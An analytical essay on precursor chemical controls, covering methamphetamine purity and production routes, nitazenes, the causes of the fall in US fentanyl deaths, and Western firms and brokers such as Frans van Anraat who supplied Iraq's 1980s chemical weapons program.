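The small decline in purity may not reflect a change in production. DEA gives two averages for 2024 in its text and a third, 96.3 percent, in a chart. The share of samples from the Mexican border also fell, from 29 percent in 2022 to 20 percent in 2024. The fall in the P2P share isn't clear evidence of a return to pseudoephedrine either, because chemists couldn't identify how some of the other samples were made. Very pure samples can lack the impurities needed to identify the production method.

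Users probably get a weaker product than these averages suggest. In 2024 about 90 percent of the border samples were undiluted, but 29 percent of samples from the Southeast contained a common filler. Even DEA's "small" category includes amounts up to about half a kilogram, far more than most users buy. *Purity of consumer-level methamphetamine samples and methamphetamine-adulteration of other drugs*, a Los Angeles study, notes that there is little information on purity at the consumer level.

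Purity also differs from potency. Methamphetamine exists in two mirror-image forms, one a much stronger stimulant than the other, and a purity test counts both. In December 2022, customs officers at San Ysidro, California, seized about 24 kilograms of methamphetamine. The sample DEA profiled was 98.3 percent pure, but all the methamphetamine in it was the weaker form, so the agency rated its potency as zero.

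### To pseudoephedrine and back

*Statement of Scott Oulton* (Oulton, 2025), submitted to the US Sentencing Commission by DEA's head of forensics, describes how methamphetamine production changed. In the 1980s most producers used P2P, which gave an even mixture of the drug's two forms, and they had no practical way to separate them. In the 1990s they switched to pseudoephedrine, which gives only the stronger form. When pseudoephedrine became hard to get, they went back to P2P. They later learned to convert the mixture into the stronger form, which takes several extra manufacturing steps.

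Mexico's import cuts explain the return to P2P better than the federal pharmacy limits and enforcement that Oulton credits, because large producers didn't depend on American pharmacies. Cunningham and colleagues found that the share of US methamphetamine samples containing an unequal mixture of the drug's two forms rose from about 4 percent before Mexico's controls to about 37 percent in 2010. Heroin, cocaine and marijuana samples showed no comparable change.

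The U.S. Department of Justice's *Drug Availability in the United States* describes how Mexican producers adapted. Some smuggled ephedrine and pseudoephedrine from China and India through Africa, Europe and South America, some imported related chemicals that Mexico didn't yet regulate, and others turned to P2P. Output had recovered by late 2008.

The product was weaker at first. If a third of the average mixed sample was the weaker form, the rise in mixed samples from 4 to 37 percent would have cut the stronger form's share of the supply by about 11 percent. Cunningham and colleagues concluded that a sizable part of the US supply had become potentially less harmful. Their data end in April 2011, when the most potent type had partly recovered in the West but hardly at all in the central and southern states. By 2022, DEA found that potency matched purity, meaning producers were removing virtually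 all of the weaker form. The benefit therefore lasted several years in much of the country before producers eliminated it.

Oulton contrasts an average purity of 37 percent in the early 1990s with 96 percent today. This comparison makes the change look newer than it was, since Dobkin and Nicosia put purity in California, a large market, at 90 percent just before the 1995 closures, when producers were using ephedrine.

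### Whether the controls caused today's supply

There is good evidence that Mexico's controls caused the return to P2P. The change followed the restrictions and affected only methamphetamine, and investigators saw producers looking for substitutes. UNODC reports a partial return to ephedrine in some countries since 2022, after controls on P2P-related chemicals tightened, which fits the same pattern.

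The controls do not explain the high potency well. Producers with free access to pseudoephedrine would have obtained the stronger form without the extra steps, so the controls made a potent product harder to make. Competition between large organizations, which can afford better equipment and chemists, seems more likely to explain the later refinement.

The pharmacy limits explain only part of the move away from American laboratories. Police seized just 60 laboratories in 2023 (DEA, 2024) and 34 in 2024 (Oulton), but most of the fall since 2004 came after 2010. The federal limits had by then been in force for four years, and 45 states had passed their own measures by the end of 2009. Cheap Mexican methamphetamine explains the later fall better than the original limits do, although those limits had raised costs for the American producers who had to compete with it.

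The available price and volume figures are consistent with a temporary shortage followed by a strong recovery. After the 2007 shortage, the US price fell through 2008 and 2009 while purity and seizures rose. Between October 2019 and August 2025, the DEA seized nearly 200,000 kilograms.

The most recent trend is less clear. North American seizures fell between 2021 and 2024, but the UN's 2026 drug report, as Cortez describes it, denies that production capacity had weakened, citing purity that stayed near 95 percent and Mexican laboratories that had learned to reuse chemical waste. Greater efficiency would explain how the laboratories coped when tighter international controls reduced precursor trafficking. But steady purity doesn't prove steady output, because a producer short of ingredients can make less of an equally pure drug. *DEA chief says meth surge 'frightens' him* (Barr and Levine,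 2025) reported that by July 2025 the DEA was warning of a surge in methamphetamine use.

Deaths involving methamphetamine have risen nationally, according to the Los Angeles study. This is weak evidence about precursor controls, since deaths also depend on how many people use the drug and what else they take. Fentanyl spread over the same years, and DEA found it in 159 of the methamphetamine tablet items it analyzed in 2024. Some users take methamphetamine or fentanyl without knowing it. Of the counterfeit versions of the prescription stimulant Adderall that DEA receives, 96 percent contain methamphetamine.

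P2P hasn't replaced ephedrine everywhere. All 15 Canadian samples that DEA profiled for its 2024 report were made from P2P, but all 17 from Bahrain and at least half of the ten from Nigeria were made from the ephedra plant. DEA's foreign offices chose these samples, so they don't show how common each method is. The ephedra samples are still evidence of a way around controls on chemical factories, because the plant is a natural source of ephedrine.

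### Small improvised laboratories

The Mexican shortage also increased production in the United States. The Justice Department reports that users and distributors made up for the missing imports in 2007 and 2008, mostly with small laboratories and especially in the Southeast. Large laboratories in California also grew in size and number.

Home production didn't fall when Mexican supplies recovered. Police seized more American laboratories in 2009 than in 2008. People who learn a new production method during a shortage can keep using it after imports return. Here they had learned the small-batch method, which suited the pharmacy limits but burned many of the people who used it.

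The controls did not necessarily increase the total number of burns and fires. Police counted far fewer laboratory incidents in 2010 than in 2004, so each one in 2010 would have had to cause about 60 percent more injuries for the totals to match. A more dangerous method could have done that, but the counts are too crude to show whether it did, partly because police may be less likely to find a very small laboratory unless it catches fire.

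### Nitazenes

Nitazenes are synthetic opioids that drug companies developed as painkillers but never brought to market because of the risks. Some appear to be more potent than fentanyl, although there is little human data. *Price of Nitazenes for Sale on Cryptomarkets and Surface Web Shops* (Man, Barratt and colleagues, 2026) reports that US forensic laboratories first detected them in 1999 and that they reappeared in Europe and North America in 2019. By February 2026, laboratories and governments had reported 34 variants to a UN early warning system.

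The usual explanation is that when governments controlled fentanyl and its relatives, chemists moved to a family of drugs the rules didn't cover. The timing fits, and we would expect many variants if makers kept altering the molecule to stay ahead of the law. But a count of variants can exaggerate how quickly the trade moves from one to the next. Three compounds accounted for 54 percent of the 10,749 price listings that Man and colleagues collected from anonymous online markets between 2021 and 2024. Their study measures prices and doesn't test whether fentanyl controls caused the spread.

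A rival explanation is a shortage of heroin. The Taliban banned opium growing in 2022, and Drink and Drugs News' *Global opioid market at a ‘turning point’, says UNODC* (2026) links the increasing availability of synthetic opioids to that ban. Afghanistan produced more than 6,000 tons of opium in the year before the ban. Myanmar's production more than doubled afterward, but only to a little over 1,000 tons, and traffickers seem to be running down their stockpiles.

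The opium ban can't explain why nitazenes reappeared three years earlier. It could explain some of their later growth, but the European Union Drugs Agency's *New health risks for Europeans in a fast-moving drug market* still describes Europe's heroin market as resilient. Both explanations involve displacement by method, from fentanyl-type drugs in one case and from opium in the other. The difference matters for policy because a ban on a wider family of synthetic opioids might slow displacement from fentanyl-type drugs but would do nothing to relieve a heroin shortage.

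Nitazenes were linked to 195 deaths in England and Wales in 2024, nearly four times as many as the year before, according to Reuters. Part of the rise could reflect better detection, because toxicologists find these drugs only if they test for them. Many of the victims probably didn't choose to take a nitazene, because dealers mix them into other drugs or sell them as something else. Man and colleagues cite emerging evidence that these practices account for at least some of the harm. A UN official told UN News (2026) that synthetic opioids might replace heroin and do much more damage.

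### Whether bans favor potency

Critics of drug policy often cite an "iron law of prohibition", which holds that bans push markets toward more potent drugs. A smuggler's risk depends largely on the bulk of the load, so a more potent drug costs less to smuggle per dose. If it costs $13,500 to smuggle a kilogram containing 10,000 doses, each dose costs $1.35 to smuggle. At the same cost per kilogram, a drug ten times as potent would cost 13.5 cents a dose.

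That saving of roughly $1.20 matters a great deal to the smuggler but has less effect on the final price, because retail sellers add most of the markup. If a dose sells for $20 on the street, the saving is 6 percent of the price. The incentive should be strongest where a drug travels far and is resold few times, as when a buyer orders a nitazene online by mail.

The argument is also about bans in general, so it doesn't imply that restricting an ingredient makes an already illegal drug stronger. A restriction can just as easily force producers to use a worse ingredient or dilute what they have, as usually happened in the short run. Purity fell after the 1989 US law, the 1995 closures and the 2007 closure in Mexico, and methamphetamine's potency fell when producers returned to P2P. The main exceptions are two of Canada's rules.

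Over a longer period, the evidence fits the iron law better. Methamphetamine regained its potency, and a gram of nitazenes contains more doses than a gram of heroin. But methamphetamine only returned to a potency that ephedrine had already made possible, so its recovery doesn't show that precursor controls raised potency above what it would otherwise have been. Nitazenes are better evidence for the law, especially if controls on fentanyl-type drugs caused their spread. Even so, a general pressure toward potency should have driven heroin out of Europe long ago and prevented the recent decline in the purity of American fentanyl.

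## Combined indicators of the fall in fentanyl deaths

Before 2019, American officials worried mainly about finished fentanyl that Chinese sellers shipped directly to the United States. In 2019, China began controlling all fentanyl-type drugs as a class, so a seller could no longer stay legal by slightly altering the molecule. According to *China's Role in America's Fentanyl Crisis* (Liu, 2026), China's part in the trade then shifted to precursors, brokers and money laundering, which supported production abroad, especially in Mexico.

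This displacement left plenty of fentanyl for a growing market, and the US opioid death rate doubled between 2018 and 2022. The class control didn't necessarily contribute to that rise, because fentanyl was still replacing heroin in the western states and the pandemic may also have increased deaths. *Causes of the recent rise & decline in US overdose deaths* (Dasgupta, 2026) cites an estimate that the pandemic may account for up to 49 percent of the rise in overdose deaths in 2020.

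The national death count has been falling since mid-2023. If precursor controls caused most of this decline, it would probably be the most valuable result any drug precursor control has had.

### The case for a supply shock

US deaths from synthetic opioids, mostly fentanyl, rose more than 25-fold in 15 years and peaked at about 76,000 in 2023. By the end of 2024 the annual rate had fallen by over a third. Vangelov, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?*, suggest that a major disruption of the trade led to sharp reductions in deaths. (The final count for the calendar year 2023 is somewhat lower, at 72,776, and the count for 2024 is 47,735.)

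*Sudden drop in fentanyl overdose deaths linked to Biden-era global supply shock* (Petrova, 2026) describes several indirect measures that the team combined because traffickers don't report how much they produce. The average purity of seized fentanyl powder fell from about 25 percent in 2023 to about 11 percent by the end of 2024, much as methamphetamine purity had fallen in earlier shortages. Fentanyl seizures were 37 percent lower in the second half of 2024 than in the first half of 2023. Reddit users began complaining of a fentanyl "drought" in July 2023, and posted about it so often that moderators temporarily banned the subject.

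None of these measures is strong by itself. Seizures depend on police effort, and Reddit users aren't typical of people who take fentanyl, as Vangelov and colleagues acknowledge. Filter's *The Problem With Crediting the Drop in Fentanyl OD to Supply Reduction* objects that weaker powder doesn't mean a smaller supply, since dealers may sell as many bags as before. But the same number of bags with half as much fentanyl in each still contains half as much fentanyl in total. The case rests mainly on the agreement between measures with different flaws. For example, a change in policing could reduce seizures, but it wouldn't make users complain of a shortage.

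Evidence from Canada helps show where the fentanyl supply was disrupted. Opioid deaths there began to fall in the third quarter of 2023, and ambulance calls and hospital admissions for opioids fell too. Canadian traffickers largely make fentanyl in Canada from imported precursors, while fentanyl in the US comes from Mexico, so a fight between Mexican cartels or a tighter US border shouldn't have affected Canada much. But both supply chains use Chinese precursors, so a shortage of those could have affected both countries.

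Vangelov and colleagues still describe the disruption as only "possibly tied to Chinese government actions". Their caution fits the timing, because Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to cooperate on drug enforcement in November 2023, months after deaths had started to fall. China then took down online advertisements for precursors and warned its chemical companies. It listed three fentanyl precursors for control in September 2024 and two more in July 2025. These steps came too late to have started the decline, but they could have deepened it, since Dasgupta finds that the decline was fastest in 2024 in every region.

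Midgette and Reuter (2026) acknowledge in *Exploring the sources of the decline in US drug overdoses* that critics doubt China took effective action before June 2023. Reuter, who also co-wrote the supply-shock study, considers the Chinese explanation less certain than the shock itself. There is some evidence of a precursor shortage, whatever its cause. The DEA reported in 2025 that many fentanyl producers in Mexico were having difficulty obtaining key chemicals. US prosecutors charged three Chinese chemical companies in June 2023, which might have made other sellers cautious at about the right time, though this is speculation.

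The length of the decline surprised the researchers. *Study: Global Fentanyl Supply Disruption Led to Drop in Opioid Overdose Deaths* (Driscoll, 2026) explains that earlier precursor controls often had short-lived effects, and that fentanyl producers could still turn to other chemicals and methods. The 1995 methamphetamine shortage was largely over within 18 months, but overdose deaths were still falling three years after the 2023 peak. Perhaps new restrictions kept arriving as traffickers got around the old ones, or slower changes were also reducing deaths.

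### Regional timing

Dasgupta counts eight states where overdose death rates peaked in 2020, 17 where they peaked in 2021, and 20 more where they peaked before mid-2023. A supposed shock that began in 2023 can't explain why deaths had already started falling in those states.

Dasgupta, Sibley and colleagues (2026), in *Fentanyl purity and overdose decline*, tested the purity evidence by region. They reasoned that if purity drives deaths, deaths should have risen when purity rose as well as fallen when it fell. The national purity figure doubled from 12.8 to 25.8 percent between July 2022 and September 2023, then fell from 24.7 to 11.2 percent between October 2023 and September 2024. Monthly fentanyl death rates changed as follows:

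| Region | While purity rose | While purity fell |
|---|---|---|
| Northeast | −20% | −49% |
| Midwest | −45% | −48% |
| South | −15% | −47% |
| West | +9% | −44% |

Only the West fits the expected pattern in both periods. Vangelov and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.37 between purity and deaths, but two series that rise and fall at similar times will correlate even if they are unrelated. As a check, Dasgupta and colleagues compared overdose deaths with consumer price inflation and found a correlation of 0.63. When they removed the shared trend, the relationship with inflation changed sign, which suggests the original correlation was spurious.

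They also found a problem in the purity data. In 2023 and 2024 the DEA told its laboratories to concentrate on wholesale seizures of 800 grams or more, which tend to be purer. Some of the 2023 rise in purity and some of the later fall may therefore be artificial. In addition, 44 percent of the 2023 powder samples came from the South and only 14 percent from the West.

These findings cast more doubt on the purity series as a measure of supply than on the idea of a shock. A poor measure of supply will correlate weakly with deaths even if supply matters a great deal, and the two periods contained only 15 and 12 months of data. The right-hand column of the table also suggests a national cause, because death rates fell by nearly the same proportion in all four regions, whether or not they had been falling before. Midgette and Reuter likewise describe a change that accelerated existing declines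 and reversed the trend in states where deaths were still rising.

The national results allow a rough estimate of how much of the fall in deaths weaker fentanyl might explain. After correcting for trend, Dasgupta and colleagues estimated that each percentage-point fall in purity in the second period was associated with 0.022 fewer deaths per 100,000 people a month. Purity fell by 13.5 points, which corresponds to about 0.3 fewer monthly deaths per 100,000. The actual fall was roughly 0.8, so weaker fentanyl might account for nearly two fifths of it. However, the result narrowly missed statistical significance, and the plausible range is from none of the fall to more than three quarters of it. Other changes in the same months could also have produced the association.

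### Fentanyl's share of seizures

*Proportion of Fentanyl Reports in Illicit Drug Seizures and Opioid Mortality* (Dahlen, Lei and colleagues, 2026) used a different measure and produced a much smaller estimate. Fentanyl's share of illicit drug seizures fell from 28.8 percent at its peak to 23.2 percent in the fall of 2024. A fall of one percentage point in a state's share was associated with 0.018 fewer opioid deaths per 100,000 people a month. The 5.6-point national fall corresponds to about 340 fewer deaths a month, or 9.2 percent of the total decline.

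That share is a poor measure of supply. It counts seizures regardless of weight or purity, so it wouldn't change if every bag of fentanyl became half as strong. It also depends on how often police seize other drugs. As fentanyl's share fell, cocaine's rose from 20.9 to 26.3 percent, which might reflect police priorities or more cocaine on the market.

Like the equation for the state pseudoephedrine limits, the statistical model excludes any change common to all the states, so it would miss much of a national shock even with a better measure. The effect of a supply shock could therefore have been larger than the 9 percent figure, which is also not an estimate of the effect of precursor controls.

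### Fewer users and safer use

If fewer people were at risk, deaths would fall without any change in supply. *Why have overdose deaths decreased?* (Dowell, Nataraj and colleagues, 2025) treats opioid deaths as the product of the number of people at risk, the overdoses per person and the chance that an overdose kills. It estimates that about 110,000 more people would have died between 2016 and 2023 if the number at risk had stayed at its 2016 level. Doctors were prescribing fewer opioids, which may have meant fewer new addictions, and many of the people at greatest risk had died.

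In this account, the shrinking number of users didn't reduce deaths until recently because fentanyl was replacing heroin, which raised the risk to each user. Once fentanyl had nearly taken over the market, few heroin users were left to switch, so the risk stopped rising and deaths began to fall with the number of users. This explains well why the increase ended, and why it ended first in the East, where fentanyl arrived earliest, but it doesn't easily explain why deaths then halved in about two years.

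Deaths alone can't have removed enough users that quickly. An official survey estimated that 816,000 people used fentanyl in 2023, which Midgette and Reuter consider a vast underestimate. If 70,000 of those people died each year and no new users replaced them, the population would shrink by about 17 percent in two years. If the true population is larger, the percentage would be smaller. Deaths could fall by a larger share than the population if the people most likely to overdose died first. But in New York City, where fentanyl was already well established, drug deaths rose from 1,497 in 2019 to 3,026 in 2022, with no sign that the city was running out of people at risk.

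Donald Burke and Hawre Jalal connect this depletion to the pandemic. In the Cato Institute's summary of their argument, COVID-era disruption pushed deaths above a long-run trend and killed some vulnerable people earlier than they would otherwise have died, so deaths later fell back toward the trend. They don't rule out that a supply shock also contributed. A general recovery from the pandemic should have reduced other overdose deaths too, but deaths without fentanyl have stayed at roughly 21,000 to 22,000 a year since 2018. Dasgupta and colleagues point to falling stimulant deaths, but many stimulant deaths also involve fentanyl.

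Naloxone, a medicine that reverses opioid overdoses, became available without a prescription in the United States in March 2023. That timing fits the fall in deaths, but an early study found that only about 9 percent of pharmacies stocked it. Ambulance crews recorded 25 to 30 percent fewer naloxone-related calls in 2025 than in 2022. If naloxone had only saved more people after they overdosed, the number of overdoses wouldn't have fallen, though some of the drop in calls could be overdoses that bystanders reversed without calling an ambulance. Canada had made naloxone available seven years earlier, yet deaths there fell at about the same time as in the United States.

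Treatment doesn't explain the timing either. In January 2023 Congress abolished the special permit doctors needed to prescribe buprenorphine, a treatment for opioid addiction. The number of prescribers rose from about 42,000 to nearly 54,000 a month, but the number of patients barely changed. Midgette and Reuter cite a model's forecast that harm reduction, naloxone and recovery support would reduce opioid deaths from 80,000 in 2022 to 60,000 in 2032. Deaths had already fallen to about 54,000 by 2024.

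Changes in how people use fentanyl are a stronger alternative explanation. The share of fentanyl powder containing xylazine, a veterinary sedative that can cause severe wounds, rose from about 20 percent in early 2022 to almost 40 percent within two years. In interviews in two Midwestern cities, 46 of 52 people said they had responded by using less, changing how they took the drug or stopping. Xylazine also spread from east to west, as the decline in deaths did. But the evidence is mostly from interviews, and dealers may have added xylazine to stretch a smaller supply of fentanyl. In that case, xylazine would be part of how a supply shock reduced deaths.

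### Deaths and fentanyl exposure to late 2026

Overdose deaths from all drugs fell about 40 percent, from a peak of 112,418 in the year to August 2023 to an estimated 66,937 in the year to April 2026. *U.S. drug overdose deaths falling, CDC estimates, but some areas still struggling* (Jennings, 2026) reports that the decline slowed from 24 percent in 2024 to 12 percent in the year to March 2026, and that deaths rose in 430 counties.

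The White House claimed in November 2026 that most of the fall in deaths had come in the previous 18 months, and credited border security and attacks on traffickers. WGCU's *As overdose deaths fall, White House makes misleading claims* (2026) points out that deaths had been falling for at least 39 months and were already down by about a third when President Trump took office. His policies can't have caused that part of the decline.

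Urine tests measure what people are taking more directly than the DEA's purity series does, and they cover a later period. *Decreasing fentanyl concentrations in urinalysis results for methadone treatment admissions* (Giangrande and Swartz, 2026) examined 339 people entering a Chicago methadone program. Among those who tested positive for fentanyl, concentrations were 54 percent lower in 2024 than in 2023, and 72 percent lower in 2025. Morphine levels didn't change, so a general fall in opioid use is an unlikely explanation. The data come from only one clinic, and its patients were 57 years old on average, but the DEA's switch to wholesale samples can't have affected the result.

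National results are less uniform. *Trends in Drug Form at Overdose Death Scenes and in Fentanyl Concentrations in Urine* (Tanz, Whitley and colleagues, 2026) used urine tests from patients in addiction treatment. Between early 2023 and the third quarter of 2026, fentanyl concentrations fell by 38 percent in the Northeast, 34 percent in the Midwest and 65 percent in the South. In the West they fell by 59 percent by the third quarter of 2024, then rose by 268 percent over the next two years, to about 50 percent above their early 2023 level. Over roughly the same years, western users moved from counterfeit pills to powder, which is usually stronger, and deaths rose in several western states.

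The western rebound is hard to reconcile with a continuing national shortage of precursors. Mexican producers evidently had enough chemicals to supply stronger fentanyl to one region, and the rebound continued after China listed more precursors in 2024 and 2025. A shortage in 2023 and 2024 is still plausible, but it probably can't explain why exposure stayed low elsewhere in 2026. Lower demand, different adulterants or local decisions by traffickers may explain more of that.

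Data on the precursors themselves are scarce. Liu notes that listing chemicals doesn't demonstrate enforcement, which should be judged by whether officials refuse exports, seize shipments and close firms. In at least one case, China reportedly closed a firm. When US prosecutors announced charges against the Chinese company Hubei Aoks in November 2024, they said that China had made arrests and dissolved it. Traffickers can still look for suppliers in India and elsewhere, or switch to other opioids such as nitazenes.

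### How much to credit to precursor control

To credit precursor control with a share of the decline, we need to know how much of the decline came from weaker or scarcer fentanyl, how much of that change came from a precursor shortage, and how much of the shortage came from government action. The evidence on the first question is fairly good, at least for 2023 and 2024. The evidence on the second is mainly the Canadian parallel and the DEA's report of producers' difficulties. The evidence on the third is thin, especially for the period before November 2023.

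If the answers are a half, two thirds and a half, government control would account for a sixth of the decline. Synthetic opioid deaths fell by about 25,000 between 2023 and 2024, so a sixth would be roughly 4,200 fewer deaths in one year. These fractions are guesses. Higher ones could put the share above half, and the share would be zero if the shortage had some other cause. The share seems most likely to be below half, and nearly all of the effect would have come after the decline had begun.

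The fall in fentanyl deaths has been much larger and longer-lasting than the fall in harm after the 1995 methamphetamine closures, but nobody has identified a comparable event at its start. Chinese records from early 2023 of refused sales and closed suppliers would be the most useful new evidence.

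## Inspection and court records on Western suppliers to Iraq and Libya

Researchers have purchase records for Iraq's 1980s chemical weapons program of a kind they lack for fentanyl. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors searched Iraqi ministries and banks, read the shipping marks on crates, and interviewed everyone from senior managers to truck drivers. The chronology CBW Events reports that in April 1994 Iraqi officials gave the inspectors a handwritten list of the letters of credit (banks' promises to pay a seller) for the program's imports. Investigators in the Netherlands, West Germany and Belgium compiled their own files on some of the sellers.

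Iraq declared that between 1983 and 1988 it used 1,800 tons of mustard agent, which blisters the skin and lungs, and two nerve agents: 140 tons of tabun and 600 tons of sarin. The Wilson Center's *Part I*, a history that draws on captured Iraqi records, adds that Iraq delivered these agents in about 100,000 bombs, shells and rockets. Inspectors had not verified all of Iraq's declared totals (United Nations, 1999).

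### Sales to Iraq before 1984

Until the mid-1980s there were no international controls on dual-use chemicals or the equipment for processing them. Iraqi agencies signed contracts directly with foreign companies, which usually arranged the shipping. *Iraq's procurement for its weapons of mass destruction programmes* (2005), by UNMOVIC, the second of the two UN inspection bodies that worked in Iraq, lists more than 200 foreign suppliers to Iraq's chemical, biological and missile programs between the mid-1970s and 1990. Foreign contractors designed most of the chemical weapons plants, though not as dedicated weapons plants, and about 95 percent of the precursors came from abroad.

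Iraq's chemical weapons program bought its supplies under the name of a state pesticide agency, according to the United Nations (2006). The cover was believable because many developing countries wanted a pesticide industry and Western companies competed to build one for them. Zanders (1990), in *Chemical Weapons Proliferation Mechanisms Behind the Imhausen/Rabta Affair*, traces Iraq's search for a plant to 1975. The American company Pfaudler signed a preliminary agreement, but the deal lapsed because the Iraqis did not want to build a pilot plant first. They approached the British company ICI and eventually signed with an Italian company.

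The West German company Karl Kolb later delivered a complete pesticide plant. By March 1984 the CIA believed the company had helped Iraq pursue nerve agents, probably without knowing it. Karl Kolb had obtained every export license that West German law required.

The Belgian subsidiary of Phillips Petroleum supplied Iraq with 500 tons of thiodiglycol, a precursor of mustard agent, in 1983. Iraq said it wanted the chemical for agriculture, and Belgium had no export controls on it. A Phillips vice president later told a Belgian parliamentary committee that farm chemical companies often ordered 500 tons or more of such compounds. A pesticide researcher at the US Department of Agriculture doubted that farmers used thiodiglycol at all, and estimated that ordinary sales for other purposes were no more than a few tens of tons. If he was right, the size of the order should have raised questions. Phillips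 stopped selling to Iraq in 1984, after it learned that Iraq was using mustard agent and before Belgium required a license.

Some munitions suppliers could less plausibly claim that they didn't know how their products would be used. In the early 1980s, one foreign company tested shells and rocket warheads filled with liquids that simulated chemical agents, then sold parts for 50,000 shells and 25,000 rockets to Iraq. Another sold 6,500 rockets with warheads designed for sarin.

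There is no complete public list of the countries involved. The Week's *How Western companies sneakily sold chemical weapons components to Syria and Iraq* names 19 countries whose firms made dual-use sales, but it groups sales to Iraq, Libya and Syria together. Iraq also received scientific help, which no list of chemicals would have covered. The Wilson Center's *Part II* credits Egyptian scientists with helping their Iraqi counterparts make rapid advances.

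### National controls and the Australia Group

By the time the UN confirmed in March 1984 that Iraq had used chemical weapons, some governments already had reason to worry about Iraq's suppliers. Senator Jesse Helms told the US Senate he had recently heard that the State Department sent West Germany a note in November 1983 about German firms supplying Iraq (Helms 1989, *Warnings of West German Involvement in Libya's Poison Gas Complex*). British officials admitted in April 1984 that British firms had shipped large quantities of precursors to Iran and Iraq in 1983.

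*An Agonizing Death* (2017), a study of declassified records, finds that the Reagan administration had conflicting aims. It wanted to curb Iraq's use of chemical weapons but also to prevent an Iranian victory. The administration hoped that closer relations would change Iraq's behavior, and when they didn't, it reluctantly continued its financial support for Iraq.

That March, American officials intercepted a shipment to Iraq of a nerve agent precursor that had needed no export license because its main uses were civilian. They then drew up a list of five chemicals that companies could not export to Iran or Iraq. Other governments adopted rules of their own, which left different gaps:

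| Date | New control | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| March 1984 | The US bars exports of five chemicals to Iran and Iraq | Sales to other countries that might pass them on |
| June 1984 | Belgium requires licenses to export five precursors | Precursors in transit through Belgium, until December 1989 |
| August 1984 | West Germany requires licenses for plant and equipment suited to making highly toxic agents | Exports to other members of the OECD, mostly rich industrial countries |
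| August 1987 | The US extends its chemical export rules to nearly all countries | Sales to 18 industrialized countries |
| February 1989 | The European Community controls eight precursors | Equipment and all other precursors |

The European rule came almost five years after France, Greece and Denmark rejected the idea. It changed little for some members, such as Britain, which already controlled all eight chemicals, according to its parliamentary record (Hansard, 1989).

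From 1985 the Australia Group tried to make these national rules consistent. Its members agreed to require export licenses for a core list of precursors, which went from eight chemicals to nine in December 1988. They gave chemical companies a longer warning list, which grew to 41 chemicals, and asked them to report suspicious inquiries. Each member decided which chemicals on the warning list to license, and Belgium licensed none. Members also shared intelligence about particular firms, which helped them trace shipments to their sources.

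An export control list only helps if officials recognize the chemicals on it. After the Phillips sale became public in 1986, a member of the European Parliament asked the Belgian government about its controls. The economics minister replied that "T.D.G." stood for tertiary diglycol, which needed no license because it wasn't on the list. The letters stood for thiodiglycol, which Belgium had controlled since 1984.

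Prosecutions of suppliers rarely succeeded. By the end of 1986 West Germany was investigating twelve firms, but it eventually dropped the charges because the firms had broken no law. Zanders found only one successful prosecution of a firm in any Australia Group country between 1984 and early 1990. In that case, a Dutch court fined Melchemie, a small trading company that had shipped controlled chemicals to Iraq, 100,000 guilders and threatened to close it for a year if it did so again.

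### How Iraq adapted

Iraq acknowledged that the new controls had caused shortages of precursors and equipment. According to UNMOVIC, Iraq responded by buying through brokers in third countries, whose paperwork hid the real customer. Freight companies moved the goods through several ports to a neighboring country, and an Iraqi company took them over the border. The chemical weapons program also placed orders through Iraq's state oil refining organization, which had an obvious reason to import chemicals. Iraq moved much of its buying to countries and subsidiaries that the new rules didn't reach, and stockpiled some items in case they became harder to get. UNMOVIC's *Iraq's Procurement Activities* adds that Iraq tried to buy foreign companies to obtain their technology.

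All this significantly increased what Iraq paid, although UNMOVIC gives no prices. Iraq still obtained more than 1,000 tons of precursors through brokers.

Domestic production replaced imported munitions more than imported chemicals. Iraq learned to make bomb and shell casings with machinery it had imported for conventional weapons. But if 95 percent of its precursors came from abroad, at most 5 percent were made in Iraq. That figure covers the whole program, so the domestic share could have been higher in the last few years.

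### Frans van Anraat

The Dutch businessman Frans van Anraat has left the fullest court record of any of Iraq's brokers. *Van Anraat v. the Netherlands* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights' ruling on his complaint against his conviction, reproduces much of the Dutch appeal judgment. Between April 1984 and August 1988 he bought more than 1,100 tons of thiodiglycol in the United States and Japan and supplied it to Iraq through companies in various countries. The Dutch judges found that Iraq's other suppliers had stopped by some point in 1984, and described many, if not all, of them as having pulled out under growing international pressure. From 1985 Iraq depended completely on van Anraat.

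The judgment makes it possible to estimate how well he filled the gap. His 1,116 tons were at least 38 percent of what Iraq received between 1980 and 1988, so the other suppliers sold Iraq at most about 1,800 tons, or about 365 tons a year if spread evenly over 1980 to 1984. His first shipment arrived around the summer of 1985. He supplied about 197 tons that year and roughly 920 tons between the start of 1986 and the spring of 1988, or about 400 tons a year over that later period.

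On these figures, annual supply fell by nearly half in 1985 and then fully recovered. Earlier sales probably varied from year to year, since Phillips alone supplied 500 tons in 1983. If they were rising, the fall in 1985 was larger and the recovery was only partial. Iraq may also have had stocks. The judges concluded that van Anraat's shipments let Iraq continue its attacks almost in full force.

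The United States and Japan were early members of the Australia Group, and thiodiglycol was on its core list, so his purchases there don't fit the usual picture of trade moving to countries with weak controls. But the American rules didn't apply to most destinations until August 1987, and before then a buyer who named another country as the destination may not have needed a license.

After the other suppliers withdrew, van Anraat was Iraq's only source of its main mustard precursor. If investigators had stopped him in 1985, they would have cut off the whole supply, at least until Iraq found another broker. Neither of the closures that disrupted methamphetamine was that complete. His last shipments were in spring 1988, around the time of the March attack on the Kurdish town of Halabja, which killed thousands of civilians.

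Van Anraat's trial didn't begin until 2005. The trial court sentenced him to 15 years for complicity in war crimes, and the appeal court raised this to 17. Both courts acquitted him of complicity in genocide. The Dutch Supreme Court upheld the conviction in 2009 but took six months off the sentence because of the long wait for trial, according to JURIST's *Netherlands high court upholds conviction of Saddam chemical weapons supplier* (2009). The appeal judges wanted the sentence to warn other traders, but a twenty-year delay weakens that warning, and van Anraat had made large profits in the meantime.

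In *Trafficking Networks for Chemical Weapons Precursors*, Tucker (2008) used the court papers and interviews with investigators to reconstruct how van Anraat's network operated. He judged that traffickers' methods had not changed fundamentally since the 1980s, even though export controls had improved significantly.

### Iran's purchases

Iran started work on chemical weapons later than Iraq. Iran Watch's *A History of Iran's Chemical Weapon-Related Efforts* says Iran held back from using them early in the Iran–Iraq War, reportedly because of its supreme leader, Ayatollah Khomeini. The Trench's *Allegations of Iranian Use of Chemical Weapons in the 1980–88 Gulf War* argues that Iran's program began too late to become advanced before the August 1988 ceasefire.

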